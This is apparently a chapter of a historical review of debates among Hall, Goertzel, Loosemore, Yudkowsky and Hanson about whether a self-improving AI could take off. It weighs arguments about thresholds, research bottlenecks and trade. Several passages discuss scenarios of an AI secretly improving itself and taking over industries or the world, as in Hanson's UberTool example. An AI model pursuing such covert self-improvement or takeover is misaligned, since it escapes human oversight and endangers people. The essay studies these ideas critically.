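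Hall also drew on biology. Living cells reproduce themselves, but someone who knew only about factories might decide that self-reproduction is impossible, because no factory has ever built a complete copy of itself. He imagined that a mind made of software could similarly extend itself by writing more software. The example is a good reason to distrust any argument that something is impossible because nobody has built it. But copying something is easier than improving it, and the example doesn't show that a universal learner exists.

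Evolution is a closer comparison, since it has produced organisms far more capable than the first ones. As organisms become more complicated, the number of possible changes to them grows enormously, so by the sceptics' reasoning evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall inferred that some technique keeps the search manageable, and that programmers could probably adapt it if they discovered it. Perhaps they could, but evolution also had billions of years and an environment that tested every change automatically.

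His next argument, like one of Yudkowsky's, was about how far humans have outdone chimpanzees despite having similar genes. Hall put the number of chimpanzees at about 100,000, which is how many humans are born in eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, but their technology hardly changed for 100,000 years, and they disappeared within about 6,000 years of modern humans reaching Europe. Hall thought only a difference in kind could explain so large a gap, and suggested that our ancestors had acquired a general, unlimited ability to learn.

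A small difference in degree might be enough, though, as it was in Fermi's pile. If our ancestors became only slightly better at passing on what they knew, each generation could have started to add more knowledge than it lost. That would explain the spread of technology even if no individual could learn everything.

### How a community escapes its members' biases

Hall found the example of science the most compelling. A scientist takes in knowledge slowly, can hold only so much of it, and grows old and dies. But the scientific community carries on and seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. It has even learned things that conflict with built-in human intuitions, such as the fact that the solid ground beneath us is a planet moving through space.

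The community is also an answer to the argument from inductive bias. Suppose a thousand foragers look for mushrooms, each assuming a different kind of rule. Most will fail, but the few who assume that two features matter together will find the right rule after a handful of examples. When their predictions keep coming true, everyone else can adopt their rule. Narrow biases let individual foragers learn fast, and the group can still learn far more than any of its members could alone.

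Hall thought that even a very fast and long-lived individual might get stuck in his ways, but a community can search through many biases until one fits. This works only if its members differ and have some way to find out who is right. Hall's example was Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Wegener presented his theory in 1912, but the search can be slow, and most geologists didn't accept it until the 1960s, after surveys of the ocean floor had provided new evidence.

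### Whether one program could do the same

Hall concluded that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the scientific community, so universality requires no more than human-level intelligence. This is true in one sense, because a thousand human-level AIs running on one large computer and exchanging results could count as a single program.

But a thousand copies of the same AI would make a poor community because they would share the same bias. Like a thousand foragers who all assume that only one feature matters, they could all get stuck in the same place. Human scientists have different brains, teachers and experiences, so a project using copies would have to introduce variety deliberately. That may be feasible. Salamon (2011) thought variants of an AI could come from a wider range of possibilities than human minds do.

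Science also needs a steady supply of new information from outside. Wegener's critics changed their minds because of measurements, and a simulated community would need measurements too. Running the simulation a thousand times faster would not speed up the ocean voyages needed to collect them. This limit matters less for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check many of the results itself.

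The evidence that science has no upper bound is also fairly weak. It covers only a few centuries, and steady growth can look unlimited for a long time before it slows. The number of scientists has also risen enormously over that period, so the growth of knowledge doesn't show how much a community of fixed size could learn.

A more basic difficulty is that science improves what people know without improving their brains. Hall made this point himself in a later essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*. He argued that the usual picture of runaway self-improvement confuses IQ with the growing knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community. A person's IQ stays fairly stable through life, and the average IQ of scientists may even have fallen slightly since Galileo's day because there are so many more of them, yet scientific knowledge has kept growing.

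In Yudkowsky's terms this is only weak self-improvement. If Hall is right about science, a system can keep learning with no obvious limit, and he has a good answer to the bootstrap fallacy. But he has not shown that a program could keep making itself cleverer by rewriting its own design.

Hall accepted this and expected something less strange than Yudkowsky did. In the Foresight Institute essay he predicted that a self-improving AI would look a lot like the scientific community, but run faster. Even 100,000 high-end human equivalents, linked together and running at a hundred times human speed, would understand only what people could understand given enough centuries. Human knowledge would follow the same curve as before, but with different dates on the time axis.

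To support this, he pointed out that scientists could in principle carry out any computer program by hand. That is true but doesn't prove his point, because someone can follow a program's instructions without understanding what the program is doing. A clerk who ran a chess program with pencil and paper could eventually beat a grandmaster without knowing why any of the moves were good.

### Why Hall expected a slower takeoff

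If only a scientific community can improve without limit, one human-level AI is not enough to start a takeoff. Hall concluded that unlimited feedback would be possible only with a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared.

Hall put a research scientist's IQ at about 140 and suggested that the average person might be just below universality. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He offered this only as a possibility, and the evidence for it is weak. His source for the 140 figure is a web page of IQ scores. He thought it matched the roughly 1% of people who become scientists or engineers, but on the usual scale only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more. The number of scientists also depends on how many jobs there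 are for them.

Hall's other reasons were practical. He thought that even a top supercomputer running an AI full time would only approximate one ordinary person. He expected early AIs to be full of bugs, and to work as secretaries and truck drivers long before they could program. Programming turned out to be one of the first professional skills AI systems acquired. People take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and he saw no reason for a new AI to be ready much sooner.

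By his own figures, some of these delays would shrink quickly. An AI running a thousand times faster than a person could fit ten years of study into less than four days, if the study were mostly reading and thinking. On the same figures, if a computer could run one AI when the technology was new, a computer of the same price could run a thousand ten years later. The shortage of AI scientists would then last about a decade at most, and less if people paid for more machines. Salamon expected people to keep buying hardware for new AIs until an extra AI earned less than its computing cost.

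The length of the delay therefore depends on whether hardware or software arrives last. Hall pictured an AI that appears as soon as the largest computers can barely run it, so a community of such AIs would have to wait for more hardware. If working software came later, when suitable computers were already common, the first AI scientist could have thousands of colleagues almost at once, though they would all be rather like it.

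A single AI scientist could also join the human scientific community, read its papers and build on its results. Feedback could then begin well before there were enough AIs to form their own community, but at first it would proceed at roughly the pace of the people involved.

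## The case that general intelligence must come first

Hall thought that only AIs as able as research scientists could keep improving without limit. Some of the people then building AGI systems held a similar view for practical reasons: they thought a program could redesign itself, but only once it was good enough to do AI research. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company Novamente and later started the open-source AGI project OpenCog, argued for this view from 2002 onwards.

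### Three kinds of self-modification

Goertzel admitted that his three grades of self-modification were crude. They ran from a brain that learns better methods, through one that adds new neurotransmitters, to one that replaces its neurons altogether. Yudkowsky compared the difference between the second and third to the difference between deliberately changing one's thoughts and deliberately changing one's source code. That fits the examples poorly, since a new neurotransmitter isn't a thought. On the same day Christian Szegedy, writing from the University of Bonn, objected to the whole scheme. He argued that almost any reasonably complex system can compute whatever any other can, so the three kinds can differ only in efficiency. To show that they do, Goertzel would have to choose some tasks and prove that one kind of system must be slower at them, and such proofs are extremely hard to find.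 Szegedy was right that the categories had no mathematical basis. But efficiency matters here, because an improvement that takes a thousand years to find is useless.

Goertzel tried again the next month. Goertzel (2002), in *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification*, defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment, and then sorts self-modification by what changes:

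- In noetic self-modification, changes in the system's state, such as what it knows, make it more intelligent.
- In dynamical self-modification, changes in how it thinks do so.
- In substructural self-modification, the system changes its basic components, as a person would by having a chip for fast arithmetic put in her brain.

He conceded that he couldn't clearly separate the last two. The chip lets its owner do things she couldn't do before, but so does learning a new skill, and they seemed to differ mainly in extent. Still, he thought any finite system that never changed its basic components would eventually reach a limit, so he agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI would have to rebuild itself to get far enough.

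His reason for not starting there comes from an imaginary machine with two parts. A "current program" runs the machine, while a "metaprogram" looks for a better one. The metaprogram searches every program up to some enormous length for those that would have achieved the machine's goals in the past. With unlimited computing power, the machine could be built in a few hundred lines of code. On real computers the search is hopeless, for the same reason as in Solomonoff's method.

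Goertzel nonetheless considered this two-part structure essential for an AI more intelligent than its creators. He thought it would become useful only after a huge amount of other design work, for two reasons. The metaprogram must have a cleverer way to search than trying everything, and the current program must already behave fairly intelligently, because otherwise its record contains nothing for the metaprogram to learn from. This is a good argument against starting with self-improvement and hoping intelligence will follow, though it doesn't establish how much intelligence is enough.

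### Whether code is easier than conversation

In June 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about the order in which an AI would acquire its abilities. Goertzel expected it to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically improve its own code, which he thought was harder than mastering human language. Yudkowsky found this "extremely odd". An AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, and is very far from human language. He argued that it could quickly test thousands of changes to a program without knowing anything about the outside world, and that it wouldn't have to find the same solution a person would.

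Goertzel replied that most people can talk but can't program. Conversation requires broad knowledge but mostly simple reasoning. He made up an example sentence in which each man owns a dog that all the girls have pet names for. People rarely say anything so tangled, but programmers write constructions like it all the time. He also thought that programmers learn largely by reading other people's code and working with experienced colleagues. An AI without that help would have to work out every technique for itself.

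The development of language models has since mostly supported Goertzel's view of the order. They wrote fluent prose before useful programs, and they learned to program from vast amounts of human-written code. Yudkowsky's point about experiments was also good, because developers now improve these models by having them write programs and testing whether the programs work.

Goertzel and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI that reached self-improvement by Goertzel's route would already have absorbed a great deal of human knowledge, whereas one that took Yudkowsky's route might start redesigning itself while still knowing very little about people. They also agreed that the interval between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would probably differ between the two routes.

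### "They won't be smart enough"

Goertzel was still an ally of Yudkowsky's in some ways. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked, helped pay for OpenCog in 2008, and Goertzel held the title of research director there for a while. A 2007 article of his, which Proulx (2007) summarizes, treats steady progress, dead ends and several kinds of singularity as separate scenarios, and he had not settled on any one forecast. The article also suggests raising AIs in online virtual worlds where thousands of people could teach them.

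By 2010 some of the Singularity Institute's supporters were telling Goertzel that OpenCog might kill everyone. He replied in a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He accepted that a hard takeoff was possible and said he couldn't estimate the odds, but he thought one very unlikely until an AGI had "very obviously demonstrated" the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. He expected the path to that level to be fairly gradual. His research plan depended on these views, because he wanted to build AIs with roughly a toddler's abilities and study how they behaved before deciding whether to go further, which would be reckless if an AI at that level could take off.

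He put the point more bluntly in an online comment, writing that the first human-level AGIs wouldn't massively increase their own intelligence because "they won't be smart enough to do that". He said that every AGI researcher he knew could see this, and that only people associated with the institute disagreed. His comment is useful evidence of what his colleagues thought, but he didn't offer a survey.

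The comment conflates two claims. An AI with an ordinary toddler's abilities obviously couldn't do AI research. It is less obvious that a human-level AI couldn't, since humans do that research now. Goertzel's claim is best read as being about ordinary people, most of whom could not design an AI however carefully they read its code.

His critics replied that he was generalizing from humans. People didn't evolve the ability to rewrite their brains, they argued, but designers could build an AI to rewrite itself. They also argued that an AI that matched a toddler in some respects might be far better than any adult in others, including programming, so calling it "toddler-level" was misleading. The second reply is stronger, because chess programs excel at chess without a child's everyday skills, and a program could in principle be as specialized in AI design. But the critics gave no reason to expect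 this, and AI design seems to draw on more kinds of knowledge than chess does.

One participant joked that toddlers do modify themselves, into adults. Others pointed out that growing up isn't redesign, because a child doesn't understand her brain and rebuild it. Goertzel had complained about this confusion. He said that nearly all learning involves some self-modification and that it is tricky to separate the two rigorously, yet people at the institute used "self-modifying" as if it meant something special. One critic dismissed this as trivially true, but Goertzel had good reason to raise it, since he had tried to draw the line himself in 2002 and failed. If an ordinary spam filter also modifies itself, then a program's self-modification is not evidence of a coming takeoff.

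### An AI that turns up for work

A year later, in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Goertzel and Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, argued that a takeoff would probably follow once an AI was smart enough. Their one absolute condition was that the AI be able to understand its own design. They accepted the name "seed AGI" for such a system but preferred "self-understanding, human-level AGI".

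A seed AI would have to do more than follow a description of itself. It would have to think "analytically and imaginatively" about improving intelligent systems, and do so well enough to compete with the best human minds. An AI that could only run a household would fall short. Until an AI met that standard, the result would be "growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how fast and how deeply people could think. The intelligence explosion would begin when a sufficiently qualified AGI started work at an AGI research laboratory.

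They measured the explosion in units of human intelligence, from 1H for one person's level up to 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, they wrote, an AI could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. That estimate is slightly generous, because Einstein left school in 1896 and published special relativity in 1905, which at a thousand times his speed would take a little over three days.

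Loosemore and Goertzel did not require an intelligence explosion to be a hard takeoff, and would use the term even for a climb to 1,000H that took a century. They also compared a first AGI that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. Reaching 1,000H requires about ten doublings, so at a constant doubling time the slower AGI would get there in fifty years and the faster one in twenty months. They called the difference in the underlying process fairly minor, though it would matter enormously to anyone trying to respond. The slower case might arise if the AGI needed a rare and expensive supercomputer, and the faster one if it ran open-source software on ordinary machines.

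### What might slow it down

The futurist Anders Sandberg asked the Extropians mailing list which bottleneck would most limit an AI's ability to increase its own intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel considered each bottleneck he suggested and argued that none was likely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Funding for AGI was scarce when they wrote, but they expected governments and companies to compete for a working system as the superpowers had competed to reach the Moon. They also expected it to earn money by improving other people's software. Both expectations seem right, at least for an AI that has already shown what it can do.

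The objection that experiments limit the speed of research was harder to dismiss. Some physical processes, such as growing a silicon crystal, take time no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Loosemore and Goertzel answered that a cleverer researcher might get the same information from a smaller, faster experiment. They also noted that companies complain about the cost of good scientists, not about how long physical processes take. If those processes already set the pace of research, hiring more scientists wouldn't help, and it would be a strange coincidence if research reached the limits of both scientific talent and experimental speed at the same time.

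That shows there is room to go faster, but not a thousand times faster. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine spent thinking and one waiting for results. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in under seven hours but still wait a month for results, so the whole project would go only about ten times faster. To get close to a thousand, the AI would have to cut the waiting by almost as much as the thinking. Loosemore and Goertzel hoped that molecular-scale engineering would help with this, but admitted to "significant uncertainty".

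Even an AI that understands itself might find its software too complex to improve. In a 2002 exchange on SL4, Eugene Leitl raised the same worry about human designers, arguing that everyone has a limit to the complexity of the systems they can build, and that teams don't raise it much. Samantha Atkins answered that designers can divide a system into parts, each simple enough to handle. Loosemore and Goertzel thought an AI would have an easier time than people because it could connect directly to programming tools. But their main answer was that the AI could build faster hardware instead of improving its software, since a human-level mind running a thousand times faster would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

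This answer weakens their own condition, because if speed alone can produce the explosion, the AI doesn't strictly need to understand its own design. A faster chip would speed it up either way, and human engineers could supply the chip. But if the AI has to design the chips itself, it needs a hardware laboratory, which brings back the problem of slow experiments.

The supply of machines would affect the start of an intelligence explosion more than its end. Like Salamon and Bostrom, Loosemore and Goertzel strongly emphasized copying. If each copy needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of machines, but not a million within a couple of years. The explosion would begin slowly and speed up as hardware got cheaper, partly through the AIs' own work. If a copy needed only modest hardware, the explosion would start at full speed. Hall had reached much the same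 conclusion about the start, though he doubted that the AIs would end up understanding anything people couldn't.

Loosemore and Goertzel thought limits on communication were less serious. AIs working on separate problems wouldn't need to talk constantly. Inside a single AI, a working memory in which every item connects to every other could become a problem, since 100 items need 4,950 connections and 200 need 19,900. That might limit how deeply the AI could think, but they expected it to gain a great deal of speed first. Neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond, which is very slow for electronics. The speed of light would allow much faster signalling, since light travels about 300 metres in a thousandth of a millisecond, enough to cross a large building.

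They added one objection that wasn't on Sandberg's list, that human intelligence might depend on quantum computing. They saw no evidence for this and thought that, if true, it would only delay matters until somebody built suitable machines.

They made a good case that a human-level AI could become much faster and more numerous. Their case that it would become much cleverer is weaker, because whenever a limit on depth of thought came up, they argued from speed instead. They concluded that the step from a self-understanding AGI to an explosion "should not presently be a subject of serious doubt". Their argument doesn't justify that much confidence, which also fits poorly with their earlier warning against conclusions that seem too firm.

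### What was still in dispute in 2012

Goertzel took the possibility of a takeoff seriously by early 2012, when he debated Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute. Much of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) concerns how to reason, but the two agreed that AGI was likely that century and would transform the world after a slow or a hard takeoff. Goertzel also did not dispute the institute's claim that human-level AI had a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI.

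Goertzel and Muehlhauser disagreed about what such an AI would want. Goertzel had asked the institute for a rigorous argument that an AGI built without a proof of its safety would almost certainly destroy humanity. Muehlhauser conceded that nobody had published one that satisfied him.

Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would protect them from dangerous technologies. He thought people could build it without designing it to modify itself radically. Muehlhauser doubted this because he accepted Omohundro's argument that an advanced AI would want to improve itself to achieve its goals. Goertzel thought that argument held only where separate AIs competed for resources. If he was right, an AI could pass the threshold without changing much afterwards. Omohundro's 2007 version doesn't obviously depend on competition, though, because wasting resources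 would hinder even an AI with no rivals. Whether the AI acted on that motive would depend on what else its designers had asked it to do.

The exchange ended without agreement. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Goertzel remarked that the institute's people had strong intuitions but could argue only for much weaker conclusions. He said the same of his own confidence in OpenCog.

### How far this differs from Yudkowsky's view

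Yudkowsky had accepted much of this from the beginning. His 1999 definition of a seed AI as one that "understands its own source code" is close to the condition that Loosemore and Goertzel set twelve years later. In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he expected takeoff to require a minimum amount of computing power. In February 2002, he guessed that general intelligence would account for 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, with 10% for self-improvement and 10% for making it friendly. The case for general intelligence coming first is therefore mainly an argument against the looser idea in his 1999 plan, that a program much less capable than a person could improve itself until it reached AGI.

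The two sides still disagreed about how much intelligence was enough. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes three stages. At first the AI modifies itself without much understanding while its programmers work towards general intelligence. Then it uses that intelligence to redesign itself. Finally its skills, especially in design, rise to human levels. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff would probably come after the AI had a human style of intelligence but "significantly before" it was a person's equal. In 2010, Goertzel wanted the AI to match a highly intelligent person first.

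Yudkowsky reasoned that AIs have many advantages people lack, so an AI may not need every ability a human designer needs. He also said he knew how to build many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff. That claim now looks badly overconfident, but his caution about what was necessary is reasonable. An AI that was brilliant at software design but poor at most other things might take off by his account, though not by Goertzel's.

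How much this matters depends on how quickly an AI would cross the gap. Goertzel hoped to have a toddler-level AI in about five years, given some thirty people and enough money, and guessed that reaching the level of a prizewinning scientist might not take much longer. If so, raising the threshold would delay a takeoff only slightly. If the gap took decades to cross, people would live all that time with useful, familiar AIs that couldn't redesign themselves, and would learn a lot about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, later pressed Yudkowsky on a similar point. He thought there were strong arguments that AI would make substantial progress before any takeoff driven by self-improvement, and that Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too much on an abstraction.

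The idea of a single threshold may also be wrong. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote as if little would change until a fully qualified AI arrived, but an AI could take over research a piece at a time. If it did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go twice as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, which would already be a large change. They were right that a thousandfold gain would require an AI that could do almost everything. But Yudkowsky's stages, in which the AI's share of the work grows gradually, describe the progress toward that point better than their comparison of the AI to a job applicant.

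People would meanwhile be using these partial systems. In a 2011 conversation with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky expected teams of people and computers to surpass unaided humans before any computer did so alone (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). He thought this would also be true of understanding intelligence. By the time an AI matched the best human researchers of 2011, researchers working with computers might therefore already be well ahead of it.

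## The case that a lone self-improver would fall behind the market

An AI able to redesign itself might still do better to leave most of that work to others. Hall argued this in "Engineering Utopia", his AGI-08 paper, and again in February 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He treated a self-improving AI as a small business deciding what to do with its income, and concluded that it should buy its upgrades. Hanson reached much the same view in the 2008 debate, arguing from the history of technology. If they were right, a seed AI could work as its designers hoped and still never get far ahead of everyone else.

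### One AI against 30,000 people

Hall estimated that about 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, and that about 1% of those, or 30,000 people, worked in fields related to cognitive science. He assumed that together they improved AI at the pace of Moore's Law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every year or two. Doubling every eighteen months is growth of 59% a year. Divided among 30,000 people, that is an improvement of about 0.002% a year per researcher.

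An AI with the ability of one researcher, working only on itself, would improve as slowly as one researcher could improve it, taking about 35,000 years to become twice as good, while the computers on sale would double in power in eighteen months. Hall thought the AI would be far better off working as an accountant and spending its salary on new hardware every year. Even an AI expert at chip design, he thought, should sell its designs and use the money to buy better software.

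This conclusion would hold even if the estimates were badly wrong. If only 300 people were responsible for all the progress, an AI that spent all its time on itself would still improve by just 0.2% a year. Trading until it was large enough to match the market's pace and then working alone would also fail, because by then other AIs would have joined the research workforce and the market would be moving faster too.

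Trade has this advantage because a design costs the same to develop however many people use it. A chip company spreads the cost of designing a new processor over millions of buyers, while an AI that designs one only for itself bears the whole cost.

The accountant's salary is less secure than Hall suggested. He expected wages to fall along with the price of computing once AIs could do people's jobs. But an accountant whose pay halves whenever hardware prices halve can't afford any more hardware than before. Hall's argument also shows only that an AI shouldn't refuse to trade. The AI could buy everything on the market and still keep its own discoveries secret, and whether it then pulled ahead would depend on how much those discoveries were worth.

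### Would an AI be unusually good at programming?

All this assumes that the AI is no better than a person at improving AI. One reader of Hall's essay objected that a computer should do better because it has perfect arithmetic and an enormous memory. Hall had tried to answer this in advance by arguing that if programming were easy for AI, even narrow programs could do it, and programmers would already have assistants that made them drastically more productive. Instead, in 2009 he saw "steady progress but no huge explosion".

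He also thought that the hardest part of programming was deciding what a program should do. An improved program often does something slightly different but just as useful, so the programmer has to understand what people want from it, which takes the full range of human abilities. He suspected that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because they began with an AI that already had superhuman abilities.

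Programmers now have the assistants that Hall found missing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Hall's evidence that AI had no special talent for programming is therefore out of date, but he was right about where such a talent would appear. Companies built it into tools and sold them to programmers everywhere, so an AI that was good at programming would have to compete with people who use such AI themselves.

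### From 30,000 to 5 billion

Hall then imagined a much more favourable case, in which the 30,000 researchers build an AI that can do their job, resign in favour of 30,000 copies of it, and hand over their salaries to pay for the computers. As hardware gets cheaper, the same salaries pay for more AIs each year. The AIs' research also makes their own software more efficient. Hall assumed that software would improve about as fast as hardware, since a few studies had found a very rough match between the two. He calculated that after ten years the AIs would do the work of about 5 billion people.

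That is a 167,000-fold increase, or about 3.3-fold a year. Two years at this rate give a factor of 11, which Hall also mentions. He called it a growth rate of "approximately 300% per year", though growing 3.3-fold means an increase of 230%. The total is very sensitive to how quickly computing power doubles:

| Computing power doubles every | Yearly growth, hardware and software together | Human equivalents after ten years |
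|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 2.5-fold | 310 million |
| 14 months | 3.3-fold | about 5 billion |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 31 billion |

Hall's figure for a single researcher fits a doubling time of eighteen months, but his figure of 5 billion fits one of fourteen months. He probably took growth of 60% a year and compounded it continuously, which gives 82% a year. The mistake makes his final number about sixteen times too large, but it doesn't affect the case for trade.

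He presented 3.3-fold a year as an upper bound. Most technologies improve quickly at first and then level off. Processors, memory and networks improve at different speeds, and the slowest would hold back the rest. He also didn't expect a whole profession to give its salaries to machines.

But Hall's growth calculation leaves out an effect he acknowledged himself, that more minds would speed up research. When he worked out what one AI could do, he assumed that every researcher adds the same amount, so 60,000 researchers would make progress twice as fast as 30,000. In the later growth calculation, the workforce grows to the equivalent of 5 billion people while the pace of progress stays the same. Research problems may well get harder quickly enough to cancel the effect, but an upper bound shouldn't depend on that.

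### Many small improvements

Hanson's case starts with how technology improves. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special issue, he pointed out that a tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Most improvements are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. The more parts a system has, the more smoothly it tends to improve, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made.

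He thought growth could still speed up sharply. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, the farming population doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 15. Each transition made growth 60 to 250 times faster. He wrote that another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, although dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks. Even doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, much faster than Hall's upper bound for AI researchers.

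Hanson thought machines could cause such a change by doing most human work cheaply. He expected the first of them to be copies of human brains running on computers. This was a poor guess, since progress has come from training neural networks, but his economic argument doesn't depend on how the machines are built. The whole economy would speed up together, because cheap labour is useful in every part of it. He doubted only that one machine could make a long series of improvements on its own, unnoticed, and then take over the world.

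### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson explained his doubts with UberTool, the imaginary company with which he had opened the debate. Some tools help improve other tools, and sometimes they form a loop. Faster computers run better chip-design software, for example, and engineers use that software to design faster computers. When the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly, which Hanson called a storm. Storms usually run out soon, and he thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

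Robin Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that claims to have found a set of tools that can improve one another. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements secret and use them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue this way until it is ready to take over most industries. Hanson asked why the same plan should sound more reasonable with an AI in place of the company.

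His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. He assembled a skilled team, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He had understood the most powerful invention of the century long before almost anyone else, yet his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools don't seem to have made it unusually productive, even at making tools.

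Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart is only one case, and he never set out to take over the world. But Hanson had picked him as the person who came closest to trying the UberTool plan, and even Engelbart fell far short of its goal.

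Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have succeeded, and gave his reasons in a post later included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). If Engelbart expects a word processor to make writers 20% more productive, but the typewriter accounts for only a tenth as much of their effort as he thinks, the real gain is 2%. Most of the work of writing happens in the writer's brain, which the software can't improve, and the same is true of inventing better software. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's pile, *k* was far below 1.

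Engelbart's team also depended on everyone else. Yudkowsky imagined a company that makes only 1% of the technical progress it uses. If the company becomes 50% better at research, its overall progress speeds up by just 0.5%. It would gain very little by keeping its tools secret, so it might as well sell them. But Yudkowsky thought it would be "a different story" if UberTool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the outside world's thinking.

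Hanson didn't see why minds should be a special case. In the comments on *recursion magic*, he noted that many innovations had opened up new things for people to improve, and asked why Yudkowsky called the process recursive only when it changed the mind's own architecture. Yudkowsky's 1% suggests a better way to draw the distinction, by how much of the progress a project relies on could come from the project itself. An AI could in principle make a large share of that progress, because it could do the thinking as well as supply the tools, but so could a large enough company.

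### How far ahead one project could get

According to Hanson, one competitor tends to get further ahead of the others when success depends on a few crucial design choices and when each win makes the next one easier. Leads tend to be smaller when companies need one another's products, follow common standards or can easily find out what their rivals are doing. He thought farming and industry had given their winners smaller leads than earlier changes had, mainly because information leaked more easily.

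Yudkowsky accepted the whole list. He added that a competitor's lead grows when it can quickly use its output to improve itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't.

By the end of the debate, Hanson thought the main question was how much an AI's ability depended on its architecture, or basic design, and how much on its content, the many smaller pieces that fill in that design. If most AIs had similar architectures and improved by adding content, they could share it, and the whole field might advance quickly without any one project leaving the rest behind. To pull far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful insights, each making the next possible. Twenty insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that would be far from enough. He had seen no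 sign of such a series in AI research, only many variations on a few old ideas.

Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated AIs as cheap people and never asked what would happen if someone improved the minds themselves. He wrote that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human, and that 10,000 researchers can't do in one year what 100 can do in 100 years. This is also a fair criticism of Hall's calculation, which counts AIs in human equivalents and so leaves out the possibility of an AI that can solve problems no number of people could.

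He also questioned whether specialists would always win. He noted that most computers do their own calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, even though sending data costs almost nothing. But those computers contain parts from many specialised companies, so his example shows that a finished machine can work alone. It has little bearing on whether a machine could keep up if it had to improve alone.

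Language models don't fit neatly with either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view. Companies have improved them largely by training fairly similar designs on more data with more computing power, which is close to what Hanson meant by adding content. But he imagined AIs built from many small, shareable pieces, whereas a single language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. Yudkowsky's expectation that general ability would matter more than a collection of special skills has held up better.

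### UberTools that sell their tools

The leading AI companies follow part of UberTool's plan by using their own AI to help build the next version, but they also sell that AI. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic was earning about $14 million per employee in May 2026 and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies.

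Much of the money goes back into computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Like Hall's accountant, Anthropic earns money from customers and spends it on upgrades, but on a much larger scale.

He underestimated how much such a business could reinvest. He assumed it could reinvest about 10% of its resources because he thought it could spend only its profits, but companies can also spend their investors' money. He also dismissed AI laboratories as too poorly equipped to matter, and didn't foresee how much of their investors' money AI companies would spend.

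So far none of these companies has pulled far ahead of the others. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Information also leaks, as Hanson expected. Many Chinese developers publish their trained models, which reveals far more to competitors than a product demonstration would. But only a few companies can afford this much computing, and each has its newest model before its customers do. If that model were good enough at research, the company could gain more by using it privately for a few months before selling it. Hanson's argument would then depend on how much progress the company could make in those months.

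### The falling price of AI

Recent prices provide a partial check on Hall's upper bound. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI) has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The full report, Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

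This 13 isn't directly comparable with Hall's 3.3, because a benchmark score measures how well an AI answers test questions, and good research takes much more than that. Hall's AIs lived on a fixed income, so if the price of an AI researcher did fall 13-fold every year, the same salaries would pay for 5 billion human equivalents in less than five years. Stewart reports an estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, but that isn't comparable with Hall's 5 billion for the same reason. It is an upper limit that assumes the agents run on cheap models, which are unlikely to match research scientists.

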